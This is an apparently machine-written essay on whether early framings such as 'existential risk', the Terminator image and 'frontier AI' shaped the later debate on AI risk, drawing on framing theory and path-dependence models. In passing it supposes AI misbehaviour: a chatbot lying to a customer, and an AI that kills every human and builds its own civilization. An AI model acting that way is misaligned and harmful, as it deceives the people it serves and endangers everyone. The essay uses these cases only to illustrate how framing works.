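# Path dependence of early framings in the debate on AI risk

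## What a framing is, and how AI risk became a public subject

In the debate on AI risk, researchers, companies, governments and the public argue over what harm artificial intelligence might do, how likely that harm is and who should prevent it. Much of the debate relies on a few words and images. People who warned early about advanced AI spoke of "existential risk" and "doom". Journalists who covered the warnings often illustrated them with the robot from the *Terminator* films, and since 2023 governments and companies have written about "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models of the day. Some of these words and images are decades older than the systems they now describe. That raises the possibility of path dependence, in which earlier events change the probabilities of later ones. The early vocabulary may have shaped the later debate, including its split between people who worry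 most about extinction and people who worry most about the harm AI already does.

### Frames, terms and images

Scholars of communication call a way of presenting an issue a frame. In a widely used definition from *Framing*, the American political communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) says that to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient ("more noticeable, meaningful, or memorable") so that the audience leans towards one interpretation. A complete frame includes a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, though many texts contain only some of these. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression" as the moral judgement, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

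The best-known evidence that framing matters is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this wording, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same options in terms of deaths (400 will die, or a one-third chance that nobody will), only 22 percent chose it. The experiment is strong evidence about a single choice at a single moment, but much weaker evidence about whether a framing can keep shaping a public debate for twenty years. Entman also warns that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers.

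Entman treats keywords, stock phrases and stereotyped images as places in a text where a frame appears, so a term such as "existential risk" or an image such as a metal skull with red eyes can be a sign of a frame without being one. The same term can also appear in different frames. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describe a dispute among AI safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing their systems' capabilities or to make sure that the developers they consider most responsible stay in the lead. Both camps may speak of extinction risk, but they want nearly opposite responses to it.

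Still, terms have some effect of their own. Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson's observation about "affirmative action", notes that once a term is in general use, a speaker who picks another may lose credibility or not make sense to the audience. Evidence that a word has stuck is therefore not automatically evidence that the frame behind it has stuck, or vice versa.

### One incident, three descriptions

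Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help obtaining a dangerous pathogen and gets useful answers. The user is now closer to having a weapon, but nobody has died. Here are three ways to describe what happened, each with Entman's four parts filled in.

| | Product defect | Criminal misuse | Step towards extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A company sold a product that fails dangerously in foreseeable use | A person tried to make a weapon | AI puts the means of mass killing within reach of more and more people |
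| Cause | Poor design and testing | The user's intent | Competition to build ever more capable models |
| Judgement | The company was negligent | The user is guilty | Developers and governments are gambling with everyone's lives |
| Remedy | Lawsuits, recalls, product standards | Investigation, prosecution, screening of customers | Limits on the most capable models, agreements between states |

The facts are the same in every column, but the framing changes who has to answer for them. If the chatbot is a defective product, the company has to answer in court. American officials already treat chatbots this way for other harms. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over claims that the chatbot harms minors, using a consumer-protection template from an earlier case against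 Meta. If the incident is a crime, the focus shifts to the user, and the company is more like a supplier whose records help the police.

When the incident is described as an extinction risk, this user and this company don't matter very much. The incident is one example of a trend, and governments and the leading developers as a group must act because they can change the trend. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has described the pathogen case in roughly this way. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, reports that AI-made bioweapons were on Hendrycks's list of "pathways to societal-scale risks".

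The choice of description also affects which laws look adequate. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily thinks existing liability law could deal with some specific harms from AI but would be inadequate for existential risk. That seems right, because courts award damages after an injury, and after an extinction there is nobody to sue or to pay. Yet a lawyer who starts from the product-defect description may never consider this problem, because that description leaves it out. Entman argues more generally that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes.

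All three descriptions can be true of the same incident, and a sensible government might act on all of them. It would still have to decide which office takes the case first and which budget pays for it.

### Two communities

Two groups have written much of the public description of AI risk. The first is the AI safety community, made up of researchers and advocates whose main concerns are loss of human control over advanced AI, severe misuse and extinction. Its members study how to make powerful systems behave as intended and how to test them for dangerous abilities, and many of them press for binding rules on the companies that build the most capable models.

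The AI ethics community consists of researchers and advocates concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and present harms, meaning damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and misinformation. They study systems in use, document whom those systems harm, and press the companies and public bodies responsible for them to answer for the results.

Some people belong to both the AI safety and AI ethics communities, but relations between the two have often been bad. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a field guide to American AI politics, lists them as two of six factions.

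### From 1984 to 2026

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator*, released in October 1984, a military computer network starts a nuclear war and sends a killing machine back in time. Editors still use pictures of that machine to illustrate dangerous AI. Scholars had begun to speculate earlier. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". It would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the later field back to arguments of this kind and describes most of the thought before 2000 on human-level AI and its alignment with human values as extremely speculative.

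In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which initially aimed to build safe advanced AI itself and only later focused mainly on the dangers. In the following decade Yudkowsky argued that a system able to improve itself quickly could gain nearly absolute physical power over the world, so everything would depend on whether its makers had made it "Friendly". The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "existential risk" in a 2002 paper as, roughly, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* presented both writers' arguments to a general audience and was praised by Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Burden et al., who write from inside the field, argue that attention to the book and to the rapid advance of machine learning together rallied researchers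 and funding. The book's own contribution is hard to tell because the two happened at the same time.

A chronology of research on present harms would have other dates, such as March 2021, when Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critique of ever-larger language models.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months AI risk had stopped being a specialist subject. The first big public document was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They included Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and numbered 27,565 by 5 May. The letter covered more than the danger of runaway machines, for which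 people tend to remember it. Its four rhetorical questions concerned propaganda, the loss of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control of civilization. The proposed remedies included tracking large pools of computing power, watermarks, and liability for harm. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper is first in the letter's list of references, just above *Superintelligence*.

The Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May 2023 was deliberately narrower. Its single sentence called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most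 severe risks, and a short text might open up discussion. The sentence contains about half of Entman's four parts of a frame. It gives a problem and a judgement of how much the problem matters, but no cause beyond "AI" and no particular remedy. This is presumably why executives and critics of their companies could sign the same text.

The comparison in the sentence changed even before it reached the press. The signatories had compared priorities, but the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) compared the dangers themselves: "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The release also calls for action on harms "already being felt across the world", which the sentence that newspapers reprinted does not mention.

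Governments then took up the subject. On 1 and 2 November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the aim was to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", the hosts' chosen term. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They listed fairness, bias, privacy and accountability among the issues they called "critically important". They then singled out deliberate misuse and loss of control at the frontier, with special concern for cybersecurity and biotechnology. Most of the work programme, including the detailed agenda and the promised research network, concerned these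 frontier risks rather than present harms.

By the US elections of November 2026, AI had become an ordinary campaign issue. In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements on "tech accountability". From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech. A few candidates warned of AI's dangers, but far more talked about the cost of living, corruption and data centers, the large computing sites on which AI runs. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews unseated a senator she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline", according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centers nationwide, by Mills's account, amid complaints about electricity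 bills and water.

Estimates of how much any of this moved votes depend on the question pollsters asked. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whom Mills quotes, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at one percent. The figures are probably compatible, because a voter can call several issues major and still put another one first. Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI decided few contests outside certain local races and ballot measures.

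### The question

Writers were describing AI risk in terms of extinction well before most people had used a chatbot. That language reached heads of government within a year of ChatGPT's release, but three years later many voters were angry about something else. Did the order in which these framings appeared change the debate, or would it have ended up in the same place anyway?

Entman gives one reason to think that the order of framings could matter. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders argued over whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first. They did not discuss negotiation, so journalists did not treat it as news, and it won few supporters. Leaders therefore felt no pressure to discuss it, and the debate stayed narrow. Something similar could have happened with AI risk if ministers and reporters, suddenly needing a way to talk about ChatGPT, adopted the language that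 Bostrom and Yudkowsky already used.

But Good had reached the problem of control by 1965 through a short argument, without a film to prompt him, and other people could have found the same argument once machines became capable enough to make it seem urgent. A chatbot that helps someone work on a pathogen would alarm even a government that had never heard the phrase "existential risk". The dates fit both accounts, so choosing between them requires some idea of how the debate would have differed if the words had come in a different order or from different people.

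## What path dependence means and how it could be shown

Railway history has a case where the alternative is fairly clear. Over half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. The economic historian Douglas Puffert traces that width, or gauge, to horse-drawn coal carts at a few mines near Newcastle. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with the carts there and kept their gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. A rival team for the same contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and engineers since then have mostly favoured a wider gauge than Stephenson's. But new lines had to connect with old ones, so their builders copied the existing gauge. If the rival team had won, trains in much of the world might well run on wider track today.

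People who think a few early voices fixed the terms of the AI debate are claiming that its language is path dependent. Words are much easier to replace than railway track, since a newspaper can change its vocabulary overnight. So the claim needs a more exact definition of path dependence than "history matters", and some idea of what would count as evidence.

### Outcomes and equilibria

The American social scientist Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, sets out such definitions. Write *h*ₜ for everything that has happened up to time *t*, and *x*ₜ₊₁ for what happens next. Then

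*x*ₜ₊₁ = *G*ₜ(*h*ₜ),

where *G* is a rule that turns a history into the next outcome or, more often, into a probability for each possible outcome. A process shows outcome dependence if what happens in a given period depends on what happened before. It shows equilibrium dependence if the past also affects the proportions in which outcomes occur in the long run.

Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but outcome dependence can occur without equilibrium dependence. In early Stuart England, men took turns in elected office, so who held a seat in a given period depended on who had held it before. Over the long run, each eligible man held it about equally often, regardless of who went first. Similarly, editors in June 2023 may have written "extinction" in headlines because the Center for AI Safety had just used the word. That would be outcome dependence, but the debate might still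 settle in 2040 where it would have settled anyway.

It is much harder to show that the past matters in the long run. Page cites the Ergodic Theorem, a mathematical result about processes with a finite number of possible states. If the rules for moving between states never change, and any state can eventually be reached from any other, however improbable the route, then the process has the same long-run distribution whatever its history. Anyone who claims that an early frame has lasting influence therefore has to say which of these conditions fails. For AI, the best candidate is probably the condition that the rules stay fixed, because a new law or a well-funded institute can change the circumstances in which later speakers choose their words.

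Early path dependence also differs from sensitivity to initial conditions, an idea from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, the starting point determines everything that follows, with no randomness, and a tiny difference at the start grows at every step. Under early path dependence, early and partly random events shift the odds of later ones without determining them. Page's example is the common law, where judges give weight to old decisions but sometimes overturn them. Claims about Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's influence are plausible only in this weaker form, since nobody could have predicted the headlines of 2023 from a philosophy paper published in 2002.

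Many writers equate path dependence with increasing returns, where each use of an option makes its next use more likely. Page argues that increasing returns are neither sufficient nor necessary for the past to affect the long run. A century ago, petrol, steam and electric cars all became cheaper and more convenient as more people bought them, and electric cars initially outsold petrol ones. But farmers could carry petrol home in a can, and most Americans lived in the country, so Page thinks petrol would win almost every time if history ran again. A frame that fits the facts better than its rivals could also gain users through increasing returns, and its early use would explain little of its success.

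Page shows that increasing returns are not necessary for path dependence by imagining an urn with balls of four colours. Each time a red ball is drawn, a maroon one is added, and each time a maroon ball is drawn, a red one is added. Green and brown are paired in the same way. Drawing a colour does not make that colour more likely to be drawn next, but it does make a draw from its pair more likely, and each pair's share of the urn can settle at any level. Two terms that support each other could behave like this even if neither would spread alone.

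Page thinks that scholars have neglected crowding out, in which one choice makes the alternatives less attractive. He illustrates it with five typewriter customers, numbered 1 to 5, who can buy a QWERTY keyboard, a rival design or both, at $5 each. Each customer values either keyboard at $2 times the customer's number, plus $2 for every keyboard of that kind already sold. Eventually everyone owns both kinds, whatever the order of the sales. Page then replaces the bonus with a $2 deduction for every *competing* keyboard sold. If customers 5, 4 and 3 all buy QWERTY first, nobody will pay for the rival. If customer 4 buys the rival instead, both designs survive.

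A head start for one description of AI risk does the others little harm if ministers and editors have room for several, but it matters much more when a headline, a bill or a summit agenda has room for only one.

### Ten early speakers and ninety late ones

The standard model of self-reinforcement is the Polya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. In a version for speech about AI risk, eight of ten early speakers use frame A and two use frame B. Each newcomer picks one earlier speaker at random and copies that person's frame. The first newcomer has an 8 in 10 chance of choosing A. The second has a 9 in 11 chance if the first chose A, and an 8 in 11 chance if not.

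A's share fluctuates at first and then settles, because each new speaker is a smaller fraction of the total. The long-run share *x* depends on chance and follows a Beta(8,2) distribution, with density 72*x*⁷(1 − *x*). Its mean is 8/(8 + 2) = 0.80, and its standard deviation is √(8 × 2 / (10² × 11)), or about 0.12. In nine runs out of ten, A ends up with between 57 and 96 percent of speakers. B ends up ahead in about one run in fifty. If the urn had started with one speaker for each frame, every long-run share would have been equally likely, so the early lead has a large effect on the outcome.

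Now suppose that 90 people arrive at once, much as many newcomers joined the AI debate after the release of ChatGPT. They might split in the same proportion as the original ten, or they might ignore the ten and split evenly. In the table, everyone who arrives after these 90 copies the people already there.

| | A speakers | B speakers | Expected long-run share of A | Standard deviation | Chance that B ends ahead |
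|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rush | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 2% |
| The 90 copy the existing ratio | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.04 | almost none |
| The 90 split evenly | 53 | 47 | 0.53 | 0.05 | about 27% |

Copying makes A's share much harder to shift but doesn't raise it. Ten extra B speakers would have cut A's share of the original group from 80 to 40 percent. After the rush, they would cut it only to 73 percent. If the newcomers split evenly, most of A's lead disappears, and the newcomers become the people everyone else copies.

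The question about 2023 is therefore whether the newcomers copied the early speakers. We can't tell by counting speakers, because the total would still be 80 if 72 of the 90 newcomers had never heard of the early speakers and had reached frame A on their own.

Page also notes that order does not matter in this urn. The chance that the first two newcomers choose A and then B is 8/10 × 2/11, and the chance that they choose B and then A is 2/10 × 8/11. These are equal, and both orders leave nine A speakers and three B speakers. Page calls such processes "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path", because they depend on which events happened but not on their sequence. The political scientist Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses the same urn but calls sequence "crucial". The disagreement is partly verbal. Pierson is right that an outside push moves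 the shares more when few people have spoken, but reordering the same choices does not change the result. Someone who thinks it mattered that the Terminator came before Bostrom needs a model in which sequence matters.

The urn leaves out a lot besides sequence. Real speakers don't copy at random, and a prime minister has more imitators than a blogger. People invent third frames, use one frame with colleagues and another with voters, or repeat a frame in order to attack it. Several of Page's other urns come closer to some of this:

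- In a balancing urn, each draw adds a ball of the *opposite* colour, and the shares always drift back to half and half. This is a simple model of backlash.
- In a forgetting urn, each added ball comes out again after a fixed number of turns, so only recent speech counts.
- In a cascade, three draws of one colour in a row remove the other colour for good.
- In an urn that Page names the Burden of History, the weight of early draws keeps growing, and the first draw ends up determining the colour of about half of all the balls added.

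Relations between the AI safety and AI ethics communities have often been bad, so the balancing urn seems at least as good a starting guess as the plain one.

### Why politics is prone to self-reinforcement

Pierson uses "path dependence" more narrowly than Page, for self-reinforcing processes in which switching gets harder over time. He borrows four causes from the economist Brian Arthur's work on competing technologies: setting something up is expensive, people get better at using what they have, each user gains when others use the same thing, and people back what they expect to win.

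Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to such processes, for four reasons. One is that most political action is collective. Few people will put work into a new party or coalition unless they expect others to join, so they tend to stay with existing groups. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on the largest American voluntary associations, which found that ten of the 40 founded before 1900 were still above Skocpol's size threshold a century or more later. A second reason is that politics is dense with institutions, whose rules bind even people who dislike them, and around which everyone builds skills and connections. A third is that people who hold authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, so that a small advantage grows.

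Pierson's remaining reason is that politics is hard to understand, and it bears most directly on framing. A firm with a bad product soon sees its sales fall, but a government with a bad policy may never find out, or may blame something else. People therefore rely on "mental maps", taking in information that fits and filtering out much of the rest. Because they share these maps with colleagues, it is hard for one person to change theirs alone. Suppose a chatbot lies to a customer. Someone who has learned to think of AI in terms of lost control may see an early warning, while someone used to thinking about consumer harm may see a case for the regulator, and both become more confident in the map they already had.

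Pierson adds three reasons why political paths are hard to leave. First, competition and learning correct mistakes less reliably in politics than in markets. Second, politicians face the drawbacks of a change right away, while the benefits often go to a successor. For example, David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, refused to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" that would arise in 2010. Third, people who design institutions often make them hard to change in order to constrain their opponents.

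Pierson mostly has parties, policies and constitutions in mind. His argument applies with less force to words, because people can stop using a term like "doom" without the supermajority vote that changing a constitution often requires. It applies with more force once a term is in a statute, the name of an institute or the conditions of a grant. In his account, change continues under path dependence, but within limits that last until something erodes whatever kept the old path going.

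### Persistence without a mistake

A term can last for decades without anyone having made a mistake. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) object that writers on path dependence often conclude that we are stuck with the wrong choice merely because an early choice had lasting effects. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm, as when someone starts parting their hair on the left and does so for life. In the second, the choice looks poor in hindsight, but nobody could have known at the time. Only in the third was a better option known and available, so that people could have avoided or repaired the mistake.

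In the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) give an example of how a remediable mistake might arise. In it, most people would rather drive on the right, but one early driver keeps left to avoid a puddle, others follow for safety, and soon everyone drives on the left. They accept that this could happen but say that doesn't mean it did. In markets, they expect someone to notice the better option and make money by organising the switch. They also dispute a favourite example of lock-in, the victory of VHS video recorders over the supposedly superior Betamax. In their account, buyers wanted longer recordings, and VHS offered four hours when Betamax offered two.

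Defenders of path dependence have several replies. Pierson points out that nobody can patent a political institution and profit from improving it. He adds that social scientists want to explain why societies end up where they do, whether or not anyone could have prevented it. Puffert argues that people usually make such choices with limited foresight, so a test based on avoidable error misses much of what is interesting. He also describes a case that may meet even the strict test. Britain's railways used small, antiquated coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although by one estimate modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. The wagons had many owners, and the railways would have saved little until they had replaced a large share of them. The old wagons disappeared only after the state nationalised both the railways and the coal mines.

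Liebowitz and Margolis concede that less is known about path dependence outside markets. Pierson's argument seems stronger for vocabulary, since hardly anyone could make money by replacing "existential risk" with a clearer phrase. But the economists' standard is still useful. Under it, someone who complains that the AI debate is stuck with a bad term should be able to name a better one and say when people could have adopted it. If Bostrom chose the best phrase available to a philosopher writing for philosophers, and it later confused a mass audience that nobody foresaw, the result may be regrettable, but it was not a mistake anyone could have avoided in 2002.

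### How language locks in

In *The overlooked role of discourse in breaking carbon lock-in*, Buschmann and Oels (2019) extend Pierson's argument to discourse, which they define as a system of shared meanings that people sustain through their actions. They consider a discourse locked in when institutions reproduce it through mechanisms that include increasing returns.

A discourse can persist because it rests on assumptions so widely shared that nobody argues about them. Much European policy on recycling and reuse is based on the assumption that economic growth and environmental protection are compatible, and proposals based on doubts about this get little attention. Incumbents can also keep a discourse in place. When Germany wrote its 2019 packaging law, the organisations that had run the old system helped to shape the new one, and they had good reason to defend the understanding of the problem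 that gave them their position.

The remaining way is co-optation. People with a new idea often express it in the terms of the dominant framing so that powerful people will listen, and the idea then loses its force. Supporters of large dams in Asia, for instance, adopted the language of sustainable development to argue for more dams. In AI policy, a campaigner against biased hiring software might call the problem one of "AI safety" to get a minister's attention, and the minister might then commission tests for bioweapons risks instead.

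Still, dominant discourses are sometimes replaced. Buschmann and Oels review the case of Germany, where politicians and companies had long defended a mix of energy sources that included coal and nuclear power. The rival idea of an "energy transition" moved from the margins to dominance. In 2000 the government passed a law to promote renewables and negotiated an end to nuclear power. A later government extended the life of the reactors in 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in 2011. But the new discourse became less radical as it spread, and coal kept its place on the grounds that energy had to be affordable and secure. Buschmann and Oels also cite historical research in which many institutions with an early start did not last, because nothing was reproducing them.

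Experiments on individual readers give weaker support for the same conclusion. *How long do news framing effects last* (2016), a systematic review, found that framing effects outlasted the first exposure in most of the studies it covered. How long they lasted depended heavily on whether people also encountered competing frames. The AI debate has had many competing frames since 2023, so a reader's first impression from one article could easily fade.

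A survey of communication journals, *Conceptualizing long-term media effects on societal beliefs* (2021), found that few studies concentrate on long-term influence. Lecheler and Keer report that critics also fault single-exposure experiments for missing how framing accumulates. The research therefore doesn't rule out lasting effects on individuals. But a frame that lasts for twenty years, despite competition from other frames and a turnover of speakers, probably needs more than the memory of its first audience. It needs institutions or laws that contain it, careers that depend on it, or people who keep repeating it.

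### Four tests

Nobody can rerun the public debate on AI risk with different early speakers, and its long-run outcome is not yet known, so the evidence for path dependence has to be indirect. Four questions help to sort that evidence.

1. *Could it have gone otherwise?* Look for rival terms that people were already using, like the wider gauge in Stephenson's day, and for accidents that favoured one of them. Countries or languages that settled on different terms would be good evidence. If several people reached the same idea independently, or if one term simply fitted the facts better, the early speakers matter less.

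2. *Did early use cause later use?* An earlier date is not enough. Better evidence includes citations, shared authors, successive drafts of a document, and officials who say where they found a phrase.

3. *Does use reinforce itself?* There should be some identifiable mechanism, such as an institute, a legal definition or a funding programme, that makes the next use easier or a rival term more costly. If each use mainly provokes opponents into promoting an alternative, the process is closer to the balancing urn.

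4. *Did people who wanted to switch fail?* This is the most direct evidence of lock-in, provided that they had a specific alternative and made a serious attempt. A term that nobody has tried to replace may be locked in, or its users may be content with it.

Outcome dependence and lock-in can occur separately. A term might start by accident, spread by copying, and still vanish as soon as somebody offered a better one, which would be outcome dependence without lock-in. A term that almost any history would have produced could also be very hard to get rid of.

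## "Existential risk": a philosopher's term in public use

"Existential risk" is easier to trace than most political language because it goes back to one paper. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by whether they affect one person, a group or all of humankind, and by whether the victims could recover. A stolen car is a personal, "endurable" risk, and a fatal crash is a personal, "terminal" one. Bostrom chose to call risks that are both global and terminal "existential". "Global terminal risk" would have worked as well, and "extinction risk" would have worked for the part of the idea that most people already understood.

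### Three definitions and four cases

Under the 2002 definition, a risk is existential if the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) changed the definition so that extinction had to be premature and the potential at stake was for "desirable future development". The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote a shorter version for general readers in *The Precipice* (2020), which defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

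The table applies these definitions to four cases. The last column gives the likely answer of someone who knows only the ordinary word "existence".

| | Definition of 2002 | Definition of 2013 | Definition of 2020 | Ordinary reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A world tyranny lasts for ever | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since people still exist |
| Civilization collapses, then recovers | No | No | No | Perhaps, for civilization but not for humanity |
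| Humanity lives well but never leaves the solar system | Yes, in most versions | Yes, in most versions | Probably | No |

The first row needs a qualification, because Bostrom's definitions concern intelligent life that began on Earth, and that could include machines. If an AI killed every human being and then built a flourishing civilization of its own, the event might not count as an existential catastrophe, which would surprise most people who hear a warning about existential risk from AI. Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that replacement by another kind of being, including AI, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors are intelligent and sentient.

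Whether a tyranny or collapse counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether it is permanent. Bostrom's 2002 paper classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as endurable, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. But nobody living under a tyranny can be sure that it will last forever. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) therefore considers a regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, but odd to call it one if people later escape.

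"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of *expected* value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Suppose the future is worth 100 units if all goes well, and a totalitarian regime takes over, leaving a 5 percent chance of full recovery. Expected value falls from 100 to 5 on the day of the takeover, which is an existential catastrophe. If the rulers later close off the last escape route, it falls from 5 to 0, which is another. Under this definition, the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe even if humanity later recovers, though few voters would recognise that as what they meant by "existential".

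The solar-system case depends on how large humanity's potential is. Bostrom's 2013 paper estimates that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would add up to about 10¹⁶ lives. It puts a lower bound of 10³⁴ years on the human life that the accessible universe could support, or roughly 10³² lives of a century each. A humanity that stayed on Earth would then realise

10¹⁶ / 10³² = 10⁻¹⁶

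of its potential, and settling a few nearby planets would hardly change the figure. If people stayed because their technology had stopped improving, Bostrom would call this "plateauing", a form of permanent stagnation. If they could leave but preferred not to, the verdict would depend on whether their choice wasted most of the value available to them. Ord reaches a similar conclusion by analogy, in a passage quoted in a post for Convergence Analysis, a research group. Parents who choose not to educate a child may cause no immediate suffering, yet may still have locked in a catastrophe for the child.

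People have mostly used the term for the first row. Bostrom complained in 2013 that most discussion of existential risk had covered only extinction. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the technology-ethics institute IEET, quotes the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which defined the term as a threat to "the existence of our entire species". In *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, a University of Oxford piece for alumni, Ord argues that the term "means exactly what it says", and explains it as either the death of the whole population or an unrecoverable collapse. This leaves out the permanent dystopias that he includes in the book. When even the people who wrote the definitions shorten them in public, it is understandable that reporters take the term to mean extinction.

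### What came with the definition

The definition puts great weight on the distant future. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second would end human history. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ possible future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation, which makes nearly any other cause look small by comparison.

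But someone can worry about extinction from AI without accepting any of this. A 1 percent chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The argument from potential matters mainly when people compare extinction with other very large harms, or ask how much to spend on an extremely unlikely risk. Bostrom offers other reasons to prevent extinction, including a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us.

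The concept also grouped AI with asteroids and plagues. Bostrom's 2002 paper ranks ways in which intelligent life might suddenly end, in rough order of probability. Badly programmed superintelligence comes fourth, behind nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. Engineered germs come fifth and asteroids tenth. Ord later estimated the risks over the next hundred years, and Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* reproduces his figures: about 1 in 1,000,000 for an asteroid or comet, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 30 for an engineered pandemic and 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims. The 2023 extinction statement continues this grouping by comparing AI risk to pandemics and nuclear war.

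A list like this encourages readers to compare AI with other threats to the species rather than with other commercial products, such as cars or medicines. Companies build AI but not asteroids, so comparing the two can draw attention away from those companies. It's less clear that comparing AI with nuclear weapons has this effect, since governments control those weapons with treaties and inspections. The grouping did not depend on Bostrom's term. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, note that Isaac Asimov published a book-length survey of possible catastrophes in 1979, and that by the early 2000s scientists had already identified threats from AI, biological weapons and nanotechnology.

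According to Beard and Torres, the early field mostly studied one trigger at a time. Researchers traced the steps from, say, an asteroid impact to a global disaster, then looked for a step they could prevent. This habit fits a picture of catastrophe as a single event. Ord endorses that picture in a passage quoted in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), describing a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total.

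The definition of existential risk covers slow or delayed catastrophes as well as sudden ones. Bostrom's 2002 paper includes "whimpers", in which an advanced civilization gradually and irreversibly loses the things we value. Ord allows that the decisive moment in a climate disaster could be a point of no return, with the damage arriving much later. The sudden takeover became the standard example for AI partly because Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that a machine might improve itself very fast. That argument would have led people to much the same picture whatever the risk was called.

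### Complaints about the name

Several people who work on existential risk dislike the term. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call it jargon and recommend "extinction risk" wherever that term is enough. Convergence Analysis repeated the advice after Ord's book came out, because people kept saying "existential" when they meant "extinction". "Existential" also has an older philosophical sense, from existentialism, unrelated to survival. Greaves partly sympathizes with the complaint that the broad concept covers many cases that aren't obviously about the existence of anything.

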